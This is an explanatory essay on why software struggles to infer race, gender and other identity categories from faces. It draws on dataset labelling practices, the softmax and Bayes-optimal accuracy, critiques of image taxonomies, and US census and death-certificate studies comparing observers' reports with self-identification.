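# Why computer vision struggles to infer race, gender and other identity categories from appearance

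## How software assigns a race or gender to a photograph

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. One of its tasks is facial classification, in which software assigns a pictured face to a category. The category can be a facial expression, the presence of a beard, or an identity category, meaning a social grouping such as race, gender, age group, disability or sexual orientation. Classifying faces by gender, nearly always as male or female, is usually called automatic gender recognition. Marketers use facial classification to aim advertisements at particular groups, shops use it to track how customers behave, and social scientists have used it to estimate who posts what on social media. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells facial classification to any developer through its Rekognition image service. *FaceDetail*, a reference page for the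 service, lists gender in the same set of attributes as sunglasses and an open mouth.

Face recognition matches a face to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, and is a separate task from classifying faces by race or gender. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020), a study of image databases, distinguishes between the two tasks. The US standards agency, NIST, also runs identity verification and the analysis of face images as separate programmes in its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The term "face recognition" is used more loosely elsewhere. It has no universally accepted definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), while the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) excludes classification by race, gender or age from its scope. Some of the confusion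 probably comes from software that does both, such as Sefik Serengil's *deepface*, a free programming library with one function that checks whether two photographs show the same person and another that returns an age, a gender, an emotion and one of six races.

Matching faces and classifying them by race or gender have different standards for a correct answer. Whether two photographs show the same woman doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her, but whether she is Latina depends partly on what the word covers and who is using it. Near-perfect accuracy at matching faces may therefore be no guide to how well software can classify them.

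### From photographs to labels

Developers build most facial classifiers in the same sequence of steps. They collect images, choose a list of categories, have someone label each image, train a network to reproduce the labels, and test it on labelled images that they held back. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) documents each step for a dataset that several later studies reuse.

The researchers wanted a racially balanced dataset because existing collections consisted mostly of White faces. They took most of their 108,501 images from a public archive of Flickr photographs. After labelling a first random sample, they adjusted how many pictures they drew from each country, and they stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

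FairFace's list of races began as the one the US Census Bureau uses. Kärkkäinen and Joo separated out Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They counted Latino as a race, though many official forms treat it as an ethnicity, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found few examples. That left seven races. The *deepface* library has six, with a single "asian" category where FairFace has East Asian and Southeast Asian, so the two systems can label the same face differently even when both work as designed.

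Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the photographs. Three workers judged each face, and if two agreed, their answer became what the paper calls ground truth. If all three differed, the photograph went to three more workers, and if they disagreed as well, it was discarded. Nobody asked the people in the photographs for their own answers. Because of the discard rule, the faces that observers disagreed about most are missing from the whole dataset, including any part a developer holds back for testing.

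### Whose category the label records

A label such as "female" can mean at least three things: the category a person gives for themselves (self-identified), the one an observer or a machine assigns (ascribed), or the one in an official or medical record, whoever supplied it (recorded).

Sam, an invented example, identifies as non-binary, that is, as neither a man nor a woman. Sam's driving licence lists female. A shop's camera system classifies Sam, who has short hair and a heavy jaw, as male. All three categories differ, and this can happen without a clerical error. Moving to another state could also change Sam's recorded gender, even though Sam's face would be the same. Scheuerman and colleagues noted in 2020 that some US states allowed a non-binary entry on licences and birth certificates, while others made it impossible to change the gender marker at all.

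A category that differs from a person's self-identification isn't necessarily a mistake. A landlord who turns away tenants because they look foreign to him acts on the ascribed category, and a researcher measuring that kind of discrimination needs to know how people appear to others. Using one sense of a category as a stand-in for another causes trouble. Scheuerman and colleagues draw on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's distinction between identification *with* something, such as a shared history, and the identification *of* someone, such as the sex assigned to a baby.

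FairFace's labels are all categories that annotators assigned to the people pictured. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, a 2022 paper that uses the dataset, therefore writes "black-annotated" instead of "Black". Amazon similarly tells developers that its Rekognition software bases its male or female output on how a face looks in a particular image, and that they should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. Amazon gives the example of a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings for a role, whom the software might class as female.

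### From scores to an answer

With labels in hand, training can start. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers in it. The pixel values of a photograph go in at one end, and one score for each category on the list comes out at the other. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step converts them into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax formula, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

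probability of category *i* = e^(score *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the listed categories

Suppose a system has four categories and a photograph produces scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.5.

| Category | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.53 |
| Second | 1.6 | 4.953 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.08 |
| Fourth | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 14.054 | 1.00 |

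The system reports the category with the highest score as a single word, perhaps with a confidence figure. It usually doesn't show the second category, even one that scored close behind at 0.35.

The four probabilities always add up to one because the formula divides the total among the listed categories, whatever the picture shows. Subtracting 7 from every score, which gives −5.0, −5.4, −6.9 and −7.5, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Low scores for every category might seem to indicate that none of them fits, but the probabilities don't reflect this. If a photograph of a teapot got past the face detector, the software would assign it a race. The 0.53 is therefore the first category's share among the listed options, and shouldn't be read as a 53% chance that the person belongs to that category.

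A classifier can return "none of these" only if its designers add that option, either as another category with its own training examples or as a rule that withholds weak answers. If a fifth category, "unclear", scores 2.5 on the same photograph, it takes 0.46 of the probability, the first category falls to 0.28, and the system now reports "unclear". Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, included such a category in a classifier and ran it on nearly 200 million images of people cropped from web pictures. For race or ethnicity, it labelled more than half of them "unclear", whereas a classifier without that option would have assigned a race to every one. Many of the crops were small or of poor quality, so the proportion would surely be lower for clear portraits.

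Training adjusts the network's numbers so that the labelled category gets a higher probability. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the example, the error would be 0.64 if the workers had labelled the photograph with the first category and 1.04 if they had chosen the second. The procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error across many thousands of images. Because the labels are its only target, a perfectly trained network reproduces any mistakes the workers made.

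The software's accuracy is also measured against labels that people assign. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their network on faces from Twitter, news outlets and pictures of protests, none of which it had processed in training, and Mechanical Turk workers again supplied the answers. Averaged over the three sets, the network matched the workers on gender for 95.7% of faces and on race for 81.5%. Agreement on race varied widely by group. It was 92.8% for faces labelled White, 37.6% for Southeast Asian and 24.7% for Latino. The paper had described Latino as a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance". The network may have been bad at identifying this category, or the workers may have labelled inconsistently because they had no common visible sign to go on. An accuracy figure can't separate these explanations, since it measures only agreement with the labels.

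### Models that answer in words

Many newer systems have no built-in list of races or genders. Among them are vision-language models, which take images and text and either compare the two or answer in text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early one, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training moved the numerical representation of every image towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Because the captions took the place of labels, nobody had to draw up a taxonomy or pay workers to apply it.

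To classify an image with CLIP, a user types in some category names and the model picks the one whose representation lies nearest to the image's. CLIP can still choose only from a list, but now the user writes it. Radford and colleagues showed how much the results depend on that list. They gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace images and a list of FairFace's race and gender groups, plus three crime-related terms such as "thief" and four non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP placed 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9 under a crime-related or non-human term. When they added "child" to the list and ran the same network on the same photographs, the figure fell to 4.3%.

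Models that write their answers, such as those behind today's chatbots, can answer "I can't tell" or "possibly of mixed ancestry" because they produce text piece by piece from a large vocabulary. Testers often rule out such answers. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt listed the seven FairFace races as options A to G and required a single letter. Any reply that didn't match counted as wrong, so a model would have lost marks for declining to guess.

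Models differ widely in how often they refuse. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models, reports refusal rates below 1% for InternVL2 and between 49% and 65% for Phi-3.5-Vision, depending on the group pictured. Qwen2-VL, also in the audit, refused for 51% of Asian faces and 35% of Black faces.

A model can refuse to label a face and still associate certain looks with the label. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed AI-generated faces to a Gemini model and a GPT model and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both consistently declined, typically on the ground that appearance doesn't reveal sexual orientation. But when asked to edit faces to look gay or straight, Gemini complied almost every time and GPT in most cases. A separate classifier could tell the two sets of edited faces apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the edits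 must have followed some consistent pattern.

Models most likely learn to associate words with a race or gender from the way people describe one another in captions. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They took more than two thousand words for social roles, such as "sailor", and counted how often each appeared in captions for pictures of women and for pictures of men. Then they measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection, and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar data, tied the same word to one gender. A linear fit to the counts predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias, which is a strong correlation but not proof of cause. They could draw no conclusion about race because too few of the words occurred with pictures of non-White people. *How Reasoning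 Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that cited "dreadlocks" as its reason for calling someone a musician, and offers the related explanation that captions probably mention such traits for some groups and not for others. If that is right, the models still learn from human labels, which millions of caption writers supplied without instructions and without knowing it.

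Anyone who treats an output such as "Asian" or "female" as a fact about the person pictured is relying on the fixed-category assumption, which holds that identity categories are stable, the same everywhere, and reliably matched to something visible. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen find this assumption beneath labelled image collections of every kind. The categories may not be stable, since a census office can redraw its racial categories while every face in the country stays the same. Even when a category is stable, a photograph may not contain enough information to settle who belongs to it. For example, a person turns eighteen on a definite date, but a photograph may not show whether she has reached that age.

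## The theoretical argument: unstable categories and the limits of a picture

Crawford, a media scholar, and Paglen, an artist, spent two years studying hundreds of image collections. They split the assumption that categories are fixed into two claims. The first is that concepts are fixed, and the second is that pictures correspond to concepts in a fixed way. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

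Ontological instability means that a category's meaning and boundaries vary with place, period and purpose. An epistemic limit means that a picture contains too little information to determine who belongs to a category, even if the category is fixed.

### ImageNet's 2,833 kinds of person

Crawford and Paglen's best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures that researchers first presented in 2009. Its builders took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Mechanical Turk workers then sorted pictures into 21,841 categories, of which 2,833 were kinds of person. Of these, "gal" had the most pictures, with 1,664, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Others covered races, nationalities and jobs, and some were insults. One picture of a child in sunglasses carried the label "failure, loser, non-starter,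 unsuccessful person".

These labels fail in different ways. People disagree about what makes someone a loser, so no photograph could settle whether the label applies. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor", which had separate categories, are definite ranks that a university could confirm, but they aren't visible in a person's face. In her later book *Atlas of AI*, Crawford lists "Debtor", "Brother" and "Color-Blind Person" as categories that make no sense for images, in a passage that Brown (2025) quotes in *Ethics and AI Classification*. All three have reasonably clear definitions, and the only problem is that an image can't show whether someone meets them.

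Some of the person categories are easy to recognize in a photo. A scuba diver, for example, usually wears the equipment. Crawford and Paglen allow for such differences when they borrow the linguist George Lakoff's idea that "apple" is a more noun-like concept than "light", and "light" more than "health". They object that ImageNet treated every noun alike. The insulting labels are therefore good evidence of a careless taxonomy, but they don't show that "woman" or "Black" fails in the same way, so the case against those categories needs its own support.

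### The dispute over JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen closely analyse a much smaller collection, the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset (JAFFE), which contains pictures of ten Japanese women posing six expressions and a neutral face. Although emotions aren't identity categories, they use JAFFE as a model for reading any training set. They divide it into the overall taxonomy, the classes and the individual labelled images, and list the assumptions made at each level. These include the assumptions that emotions are visual concepts, that a woman's expression has a fixed relation to her true emotional state, and that this relation is the same for all ten women. They also object that individual pictures are given labels such as "angry" when the women are only mimicking the emotion.

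Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two colleagues, rejects nearly all of this. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) explains that he and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of facial appearance with human perception, not to build a training set. Sixty Japanese women rated every picture on a five-level scale for each of six emotion words, so each picture has six average scores as well as the name of the pose. The images come with a written warning that the expressions are always mixtures. Lyons says he and his colleagues made no claim about what the women in the photographs felt, and he accuses Crawford and Paglen of attacking a straw man.

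In an earlier reply, *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) also objected that Crawford and Paglen had shown the women's faces in art exhibitions without their consent. In November 2021, the journal that reprinted Crawford and Paglen's essay removed one figure and replaced part of another, citing copyright and consent.

Lyons is clearly right about the dataset's purpose and the contents of its documentation. But he describes how JAFFE later became a training set. Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher, suggested training a neural network on it, with the requested poses as the correct answers, and many other researchers later used it as a benchmark. Lyons warned in 2007 that classifying these pictures was not the same problem as recognising emotion. The assumption that Crawford and Paglen attributed to the dataset's makers may fit some of its later users better, since anyone can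 use the one-word labels and ignore the ratings.

Lyons's figures also support the essay's general point, perhaps better than the essay does. Only a quarter of the fear poses got their highest rating for fear, when chance would give about a sixth. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger. For one disgust pose, the figures were 66% and 18%. Lyons chose these pictures as illustrations, so the average gap may be smaller, but they show that whether an emotion word fits a face can depend on who is looking.

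### Why a wheelchair is an easy case, and still a hard one

In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) studied how Facebook and two museums describe pictures of people for blind users. They distinguished three sources of doubt about any label. The first is technical accuracy, or whether the software assigns the label reliably. The second is the nature of the category, which covers both its ontology (whether it has a stable meaning) and its epistemology (how much of it is visible). The third is salience, or whether the label is worth mentioning in the circumstances.

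Their example is the tag "wheelchair". Software can probably recognise most wheelchairs with high confidence. Wheelchairs are visible and the category has reasonably clear limits, so the tag raises little doubt about accuracy or about the category, but it may still be out of place. The wheelchair could be the point of a picture about access to public transport, while in a wedding photograph the tag might needlessly draw attention to a guest's disability.

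A tag such as "wheelchair" is also easier to assign than the identity category it suggests. A person in a wheelchair may only have a broken leg, and many disabled people have no visible sign of disability. Even if software finds every wheelchair, labelling the people in them "disabled" is still an inference.

Hanley and colleagues warn companies not to assume that success on one of these grounds settles the others. A company that raises its confidence threshold to 98% has dealt with some technical errors, but it hasn't established what the category means or whether the person would give themselves the label its software predicts.

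### Race as a political category

The case for ontological instability is most detailed for race. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a political category that institutions and other people ascribe to a body, not a property of the body. Much of their evidence is American legal history. A 1790 law allowed only a "free white person" to naturalise. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, was ineligible for citizenship because he was not Caucasian. The next year it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, accepting that he was Caucasian but holding that he was not white. A portrait of Thind could not have shown which test the judges would apply.

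The US census has redrawn its racial categories too, and a person can change category by crossing a border. Benthall and Haynes give the example of a Latin American of European ancestry who becomes Hispanic on moving to the United States. They also cite research in which people's racial classification shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, though other researchers attribute that result to measurement error. They conclude that a racial label records how someone was classified at a particular time and place, rather than a stable "ground truth", and they want datasets to state who did the classifying and under what circumstances.

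In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) add that "race" covers several variables even at a single moment. They adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who matches each variable to the questions it can help answer.

| Sense of race | Usual way to measure it | Example of what it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open-ended question to the person | Voting, social networks |
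| Racial self-classification | Choice from a fixed list on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| Observed race, from interaction | Interviewer's judgement after a conversation | Discrimination in housing |
| Reflected race | Asking what race other people assume | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture, facial features | Discrimination |

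A person can have different answers in different rows. Hanna and colleagues note that a vision system has access only to appearance, so it treats phenotype and observed race from appearance as the same thing. A picture doesn't include an accent or a surname, which might change an interviewer's mind about a person's race.

None of these writers thinks race is imaginary. Hanna and colleagues use "socially constructed" to mean that historical events and political power shaped the category, and could have shaped it differently, but that its effects on people's lives are real. This limits the instability argument, because a category that changes over a century may be stable enough for software that developers retrain every year. Differences between countries, and between the rows of the table, are a more immediate problem because they exist at the same time.

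### Gender, and people who respond to their labels

Theories of gender differ on how much of it a photograph can show. Judith Butler argued in *Gender Trouble* (1990) that gender consists of repeated acts, such as ways of dressing and moving, and that no inner gender causes them. If so, a photograph captures part of someone's gender, although the viewer needs to know the local conventions and the person may dress differently tomorrow. If gender is instead self-defined, nothing visible is decisive. Long hair, for example, is evidence only to the extent that people with long hair tend to identify in a particular way.

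Gender recognition software, with its two categories, fits neither account well. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, found a partial exception, a dataset of trans people's faces taken from YouTube. Its makers wanted to identify the same person before and after transition, but they treated transition as a move between two categories and looked only at the effects of hormone therapy. This leaves out people who take no hormones or who identify with neither category.

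People may also change because of the categories that others apply to them, and those changes may in turn alter the categories. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect and described it in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*. His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had added the larger number to the expected symptoms. After the profession renamed the condition and stopped expecting wholly distinct personalities, patients stopped presenting with them.

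Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts that people react to labels but denies that this always makes a category unstable. For that to happen, a large number of people must react in a similar way, and strongly enough to force a change in the criteria for membership. People's reactions don't change the category of Down syndrome, because doctors define it by an extra chromosome. Tsou concludes that looping, where reactions to a label change the category itself, needs to be shown case by case, which seems right. Homosexuality is a plausible case, since Hacking describes how gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had medicalised in the nineteenth century. Being under eighteen is not, because teenagers' feelings about the label don't change the age that defines it.

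Other people fit none of the available categories. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe a classification system as a set of boxes for getting some kind of work done, and one of the systems they study is racial classification in apartheid South Africa. Crawford and Paglen recount that officials there sorted the population into four racial groups by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", and reclassified many people, some of them several times. Even a state determined to classify everyone by race thus relied on people's reputations as well as their looks. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on a life that doesn't match its official category.

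Designers often add an "other" category for people who don't fit the rest. UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 faces that Crawford and Paglen discuss, labels race as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". People in the last group may have nothing in common except that they don't fit the first four, so a network is unlikely to find a shared pattern in their faces.

### The highest accuracy a picture allows

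The epistemic limit can be stated exactly. Suppose that a category is perfectly stable and that a complete register lists its members. Take one appearance, *x*, and everyone who has it. Software that answers "A" for *x* will be right about those of them who are A and wrong about the rest. It can't do better than to give the most common category among them. Doing this for every appearance, and averaging the results according to how often each appearance occurs, gives the accuracy of the best classifier that anyone could build:

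best possible accuracy = average over images *x* of the largest P(category given *x*)

Here P(category given *x*) is the probability that a person whose picture is *x* belongs to the category. Statisticians call the result the Bayes-optimal accuracy.

Suppose neither a person nor a machine can tell 100 people's photographs apart, and 70 of those people identify as A and 30 as B. The most accurate policy is to answer A every time, which is right for 70 people. Answering A for a random 70% of the photographs and B for the rest would be right for only 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), though it sounds fairer.

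Now suppose observers supply the correct answers, labeling 90 of the photographs A and 10 B. They have no evidence to go on, so they choose the ten Bs by chance. The same software, still answering A every time, now scores 90%. It has no more information about the people than before, because the developer has changed only the source of the labels.

Neither more training data nor a larger network can raise the software's accuracy above 70%. With 100 examples, a developer can estimate the proportion of A's with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 examples the error falls to about half a point. The developer becomes more certain that the proportion is 70%, but the software still gets 30 people in every hundred wrong.

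Those 30 are also the same people every time. The system places everyone labelled A in A and no one labelled B in B, so its true positive rate is 100% for A and zero for B. An overall figure can hide this, for example if the population also includes 300 people with a second, more informative appearance.

| Appearance | People | Identify as A | Identify as B | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
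| First | 100 | 70 | 30 | A | 70 |
| Second | 300 | 6 | 294 | B | 294 |
| Total | 400 | 76 | 324 | | 364 |

The best possible accuracy for the whole population is 364 out of 400, or 91%. For people with the first appearance it is still 70%.

A different kind of information could raise the limit on accuracy. If the thirty B's all had surnames that no A had, software that received the surname along with the photograph could get everyone right, as could software that asked people which category they belonged to. The limit comes from the picture and applies equally to a human who sees only the picture.

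Ontological instability changes the probabilities in the formula. Suppose that in a second city only 40 out of 100 people with the first appearance identify as A, because the word has a narrower meaning there. The best answer is now B, which would be right for 60% of them. Software from the first city would still answer A and be right for only 40%. Its developers could correct this by retraining it on local labels, but it would still be wrong for 40% of these people.

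The formula proves that accuracy has a ceiling but doesn't show how high it is. No two real portraits are exactly alike, so researchers can't count the people who share an appearance. But if a system correctly predicts the self-identified categories of 95% of people it has never processed, the ceiling for that population must be about 95% or higher. A low score is harder to interpret, because the ceiling may be low or the software may just be bad. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the epistemic limit matters for race or gender.

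### Chairs, uniforms and average faces

A critic of this argument might object that software recognises everyday objects very well, even though categories such as "chair" also lack sharp boundaries. It is unclear whether a beanbag is a chair, for example, and Tsou counts chairs among the classes that people invented rather than discovered. According to Crawford and Paglen, accuracy in the annual ImageNet competition, which used a subset of the categories and left out the "person" ones, rose from 71.8% to 97.3% by 2017.

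This is a serious objection to how they put their case. They write that the method assumes an essence that unites every instance of a concept, but a statistical classifier only needs most examples in the population where people will use it to look typical and lie well away from the disputed boundary. A large share of faces may well meet that condition for observers' judgements of gender.

Observers can agree about a person's gender or race and still contradict that person's own view of it. Objects have no such view, so if nearly everyone who sees an object calls it a chair, they are unlikely to be wrong. Mistakes about borderline cases also do more harm when they concern people. Calling a beanbag a cushion harms nobody, but a person whom observers find hard to categorize may be misclassified in the same way at every camera.

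A category can be a social construct and still be visible. "Police officer" is a purely conventional category, but officers can usually be recognized in a street photo by their uniforms. Benthall and Haynes accept that race is also both constructed and visible. They follow the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who hold that race always involves giving social meaning to visible features of the body. Software should then be able to learn ascribed race fairly well, because people ascribe race partly from those features.

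But a police uniform is reliable because an institution issues it to members and can punish anyone else who wears it. Even then, it can't identify a detective in plain clothes. No institution makes faces match racial identities in this way. Hairstyles and clothes do signal gender by convention, and many people choose them for that purpose, but others ignore the convention or can't safely follow it. The uniform example shows that a socially constructed category can be visible, but not how closely any particular sign matches membership.

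The strongest objection comes from biology. On average, men have heavier jaws and brows and more facial hair than women. Skin colour and hair texture vary with where a person's ancestors lived. These are statistical regularities, and Benthall and Haynes themselves describe visible traits as a consequence of genes and so of ancestry. It would therefore be false to argue that faces carry no information about sex or ancestry.

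Assigning a race based on ancestry requires a social rule, and these rules differ between countries. Under the American "one-drop" rule, a single African ancestor made a person Black. The South African system worked differently, and Crawford and Paglen suggest this was probably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable African ancestry. Two people with the same ancestry and very similar faces could therefore belong to different races in the two countries.

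For gender, the gap is between sex and identity. Suppose software infers the sex recorded at birth perfectly, and one person in a hundred identifies with a different gender. Measured against self-identification, the software is 99% accurate, but it misclassifies everyone in the other 1%, so people can fairly object to the high score even though it is correct.

One alternative is to drop identity categories and describe only visible features, such as skin tone or hair length. Hanley and colleagues doubt that this entirely escapes social convention. They suggest that people in a very homogeneous society might not need concepts of skin tone or eye shape, and that such features stand out because people already use them to tell groups apart. Their point is fair, but the two kinds of description are not equally open to dispute, since two observers who disagree about whether a man is Latino could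 still agree that his hair is black.

### Whether better categories would help

Brown, writing in the philosophy journal *Kritike*, argues that Crawford's *Atlas of AI* gives no consistent answer on whether better categories could fix the problem. He finds five arguments in her chapter on classification. Three of them allow for a remedy, which could be to revise the categories, to reform the society that produced them, or to stop treating people as objects. The other two, which allow for no remedy, are that classification is always an exercise of power and that turning anything into data strips away its context and reduces its qualities to quantities. Brown thinks Crawford relies most on the argument from power.

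ImageNet's creators removed about 56% of its "person" section after asking twelve graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive categories. Crawford found this unsatisfactory because the creators still supported classifying people from photographs. To someone who believes better categories would solve the problem, the removal was a good start that needed more money and expertise.

The two arguments that allow no remedy have a weakness, which Brown partly acknowledges when he observes that Crawford sometimes seems to object to naming anything at all. If every act of classification distorts, then "apple butter" is as suspect as "Latino", and the argument gives no reason to worry more about racial labels than about labels for food. Brown answers that AI makes matters worse by making arbitrary divisions seem objective. That may be true, but this problem depends on how much people trust the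 output, and a clear warning on the product might partly fix it.

The argument is stronger when it is limited to one category at a time, in a given population and with a stated source for the labels, and when it allows for remedies to some of the faults. Developers can delete the label "loser", retrain for each country and, as Benthall and Haynes propose, record who assigned each label. More data is a weaker remedy. Brown discusses a suggestion from the journalist Chris Anderson that enough data would make the distortions disappear, but the example of the 100 indistinguishable people shows one kind of error that would remain. Adding categories has a similar limit. Including "non-binary" gives software a correct answer for Sam, but if Sam's photograph looks like those of many men, the software still cannot determine when to use that label.

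## Surveys and records: when observers and people themselves disagree

Researchers can't directly measure the highest accuracy a picture allows, but they have measured how often observers classify people the same way those people classify themselves. Most image labels are observers' judgements, so a network that reproduces them perfectly will differ from people's own answers as often as the observers did.

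### What neighbours told the census

The largest comparison uses the US census. After at least three failed attempts to reach someone in a household that hasn't responded, a census worker can question a proxy, usually a neighbour, rental agent or building manager. In *An outside view*, Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015) linked the 2000 and 2010 censuses and found 3,678,892 usable cases in which a proxy described a person in one census and someone in that person's own household did so in the other. All of the proxies knew the person well enough to give their first and last name.

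Proxy and household agreed on both race and Hispanic origin for 90% of people, but the rate varied enormously by group.

| Household's answer | People | Proxy agreed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,582,994 | 98% |
| Black | 564,949 | 94% |
| Asian | 98,989 | 88% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 45,228 | 62% |
| Pacific Islander | 5,196 | 62% |
| Hispanic, "some other race" | 121,304 | 51% |
| Hispanic, white | 166,552 | 48% |
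| Black and white | 14,973 | 36% |
| Asian and white | 10,570 | 27% |
| Pacific Islander and white | 1,498 | 24% |
| American Indian and white | 19,064 | 8% |

Non-Hispanic white people made up 70% of the sample, so a proxy who labeled everyone non-Hispanic white would have been right 70% of the time. For the rest of the sample, the proxies agreed with the household about 73% of the time. Agreement was low for multiracial people even though Porter and colleagues counted any combination of races as a match.

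The high agreement rates for white, black and Asian people are strong evidence that people can report race consistently. Earlier studies that Porter and colleagues review found even closer agreement, 97% to 99%, for white and black people. For most Americans in these samples, someone who knew them reported the same broad category as they or their family did.

The low rates are partly due to the form's design. Proxies correctly reported 86% of Hispanics as Hispanic, but the separate race question had no Hispanic option, and many Hispanics themselves found it hard to answer. The options also matter in face-to-face surveys. In one study, interviewers put 96% of Asian adolescents in the right category. In another, of women aged 15 to 44, interviewers could choose only "white", "black" or "other", and they chose "other" for 76% of Asians and Pacific Islanders but just 11% of American Indians.

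When proxies misreported people who were both black and white, they reported more of them as black (5,313) than as white (3,513), as the one-drop rule would predict. But when they misreported people who were both American Indian and white, they reported 78% of them as white only. Porter and colleagues connect this with the opposite social rule, under which someone counts as American Indian only if most or all of their ancestors were.

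Proxies also appear to have relied on information that has little to do with a face. They were more likely to describe children than adults as multiracial, whether or not the household did. For people who were both black and white, the odds that the proxy's answer matched the household's were 2.4 times as high for a child under ten as for an adult under 65. When the two disagreed, the proxy's answer often fitted the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

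A worker who labels photographs doesn't know the person's surname or neighbourhood, so agreement from pictures alone could well be lower. Porter and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Melissa Herman in which college students judged people's race from yearbook photographs. The students' answers matched self-identification relatively poorly for American Indians, Asians, Middle Easterners, Hispanics, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people.

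However, the two census answers were given ten years apart, and people can change their own answers in that time. If a fifth of a group's members did so, a neighbour who reported exactly what each person would have said that year would still disagree with the other census for a fifth of them. Earlier work with linked censuses found that American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people were among those whose own answers changed most, and neighbours also did badly with these groups. Some of the mismatches in the table must therefore come from changes of identity or careless form-filling rather than neighbours' mistakes.

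### Race on death certificates

Observers also supply the race on American death certificates. A funeral director normally fills in this item and is supposed to ask the next of kin, but may go by appearance alone. In *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates*, Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016) compared certificates with answers that the deceased, or members of their households, had given to a national survey before the death. They used 231,065 matched records for deaths between 1999 and 2011 and compared the results with those for two earlier periods.

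Death certificates agreed with the survey almost every time for white and black people, in all three periods. For Asians and Pacific Islanders, who formed one category, agreement rose from 84% in the 1980s to 91%. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, it never got above about 55%, and when funeral directors misclassified them, they usually recorded them as white.

The place of death made a large difference. Arias and colleagues measure this with a classification ratio:

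classification ratio = people who identified with the group in the survey ÷ people whose certificates list that group

A ratio of 1 means the totals agree. For American Indians it was 1.17 in counties that contain or adjoin tribal land, and 1.79 elsewhere. Arias and colleagues had predicted a gap like this, reasoning that a funeral director who belongs to the group or knows it well is more likely to recognise its members. But local familiarity can't be the whole explanation. *Improving quality of mortality estimates* (2026) checked deaths in 2020 against the Indian Health Service's patient register and found some of the worst misclassification in the Southern Plains, which includes Oklahoma and its large Native population.

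Equal totals can also hide errors that cancel out. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) followed 4,135,000 people who had answered a 2008 census survey and compared their answers with their death records up to 2019. Of those who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native alone and then died, 59.0% had that race on their death certificates. The classification ratio was 1.26, meaning that certificates listed about 79 people as American Indian or Alaska Native for every 100 of the dead who had identified that way in the survey. Only 59 of those 79 had given the same answer in the survey. The other 20 or so had answered differently, and some of them may have named a second race as well.

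Agreement also depends on how researchers define the group. When they included everyone who had named American Indian or Alaska Native along with another race, the number of survey respondents in the group rose from 30,500 to 58,000, and the share of deaths with a matching certificate fell to 39.8%.

These mistakes have consequences for public health. The age-adjusted death rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives was 5% above the national average when based on death certificates, but 42% above it when based on self-identification. Most of the difference was missing from the official figures because many American Indians and Alaska Natives were recorded as white when they died.

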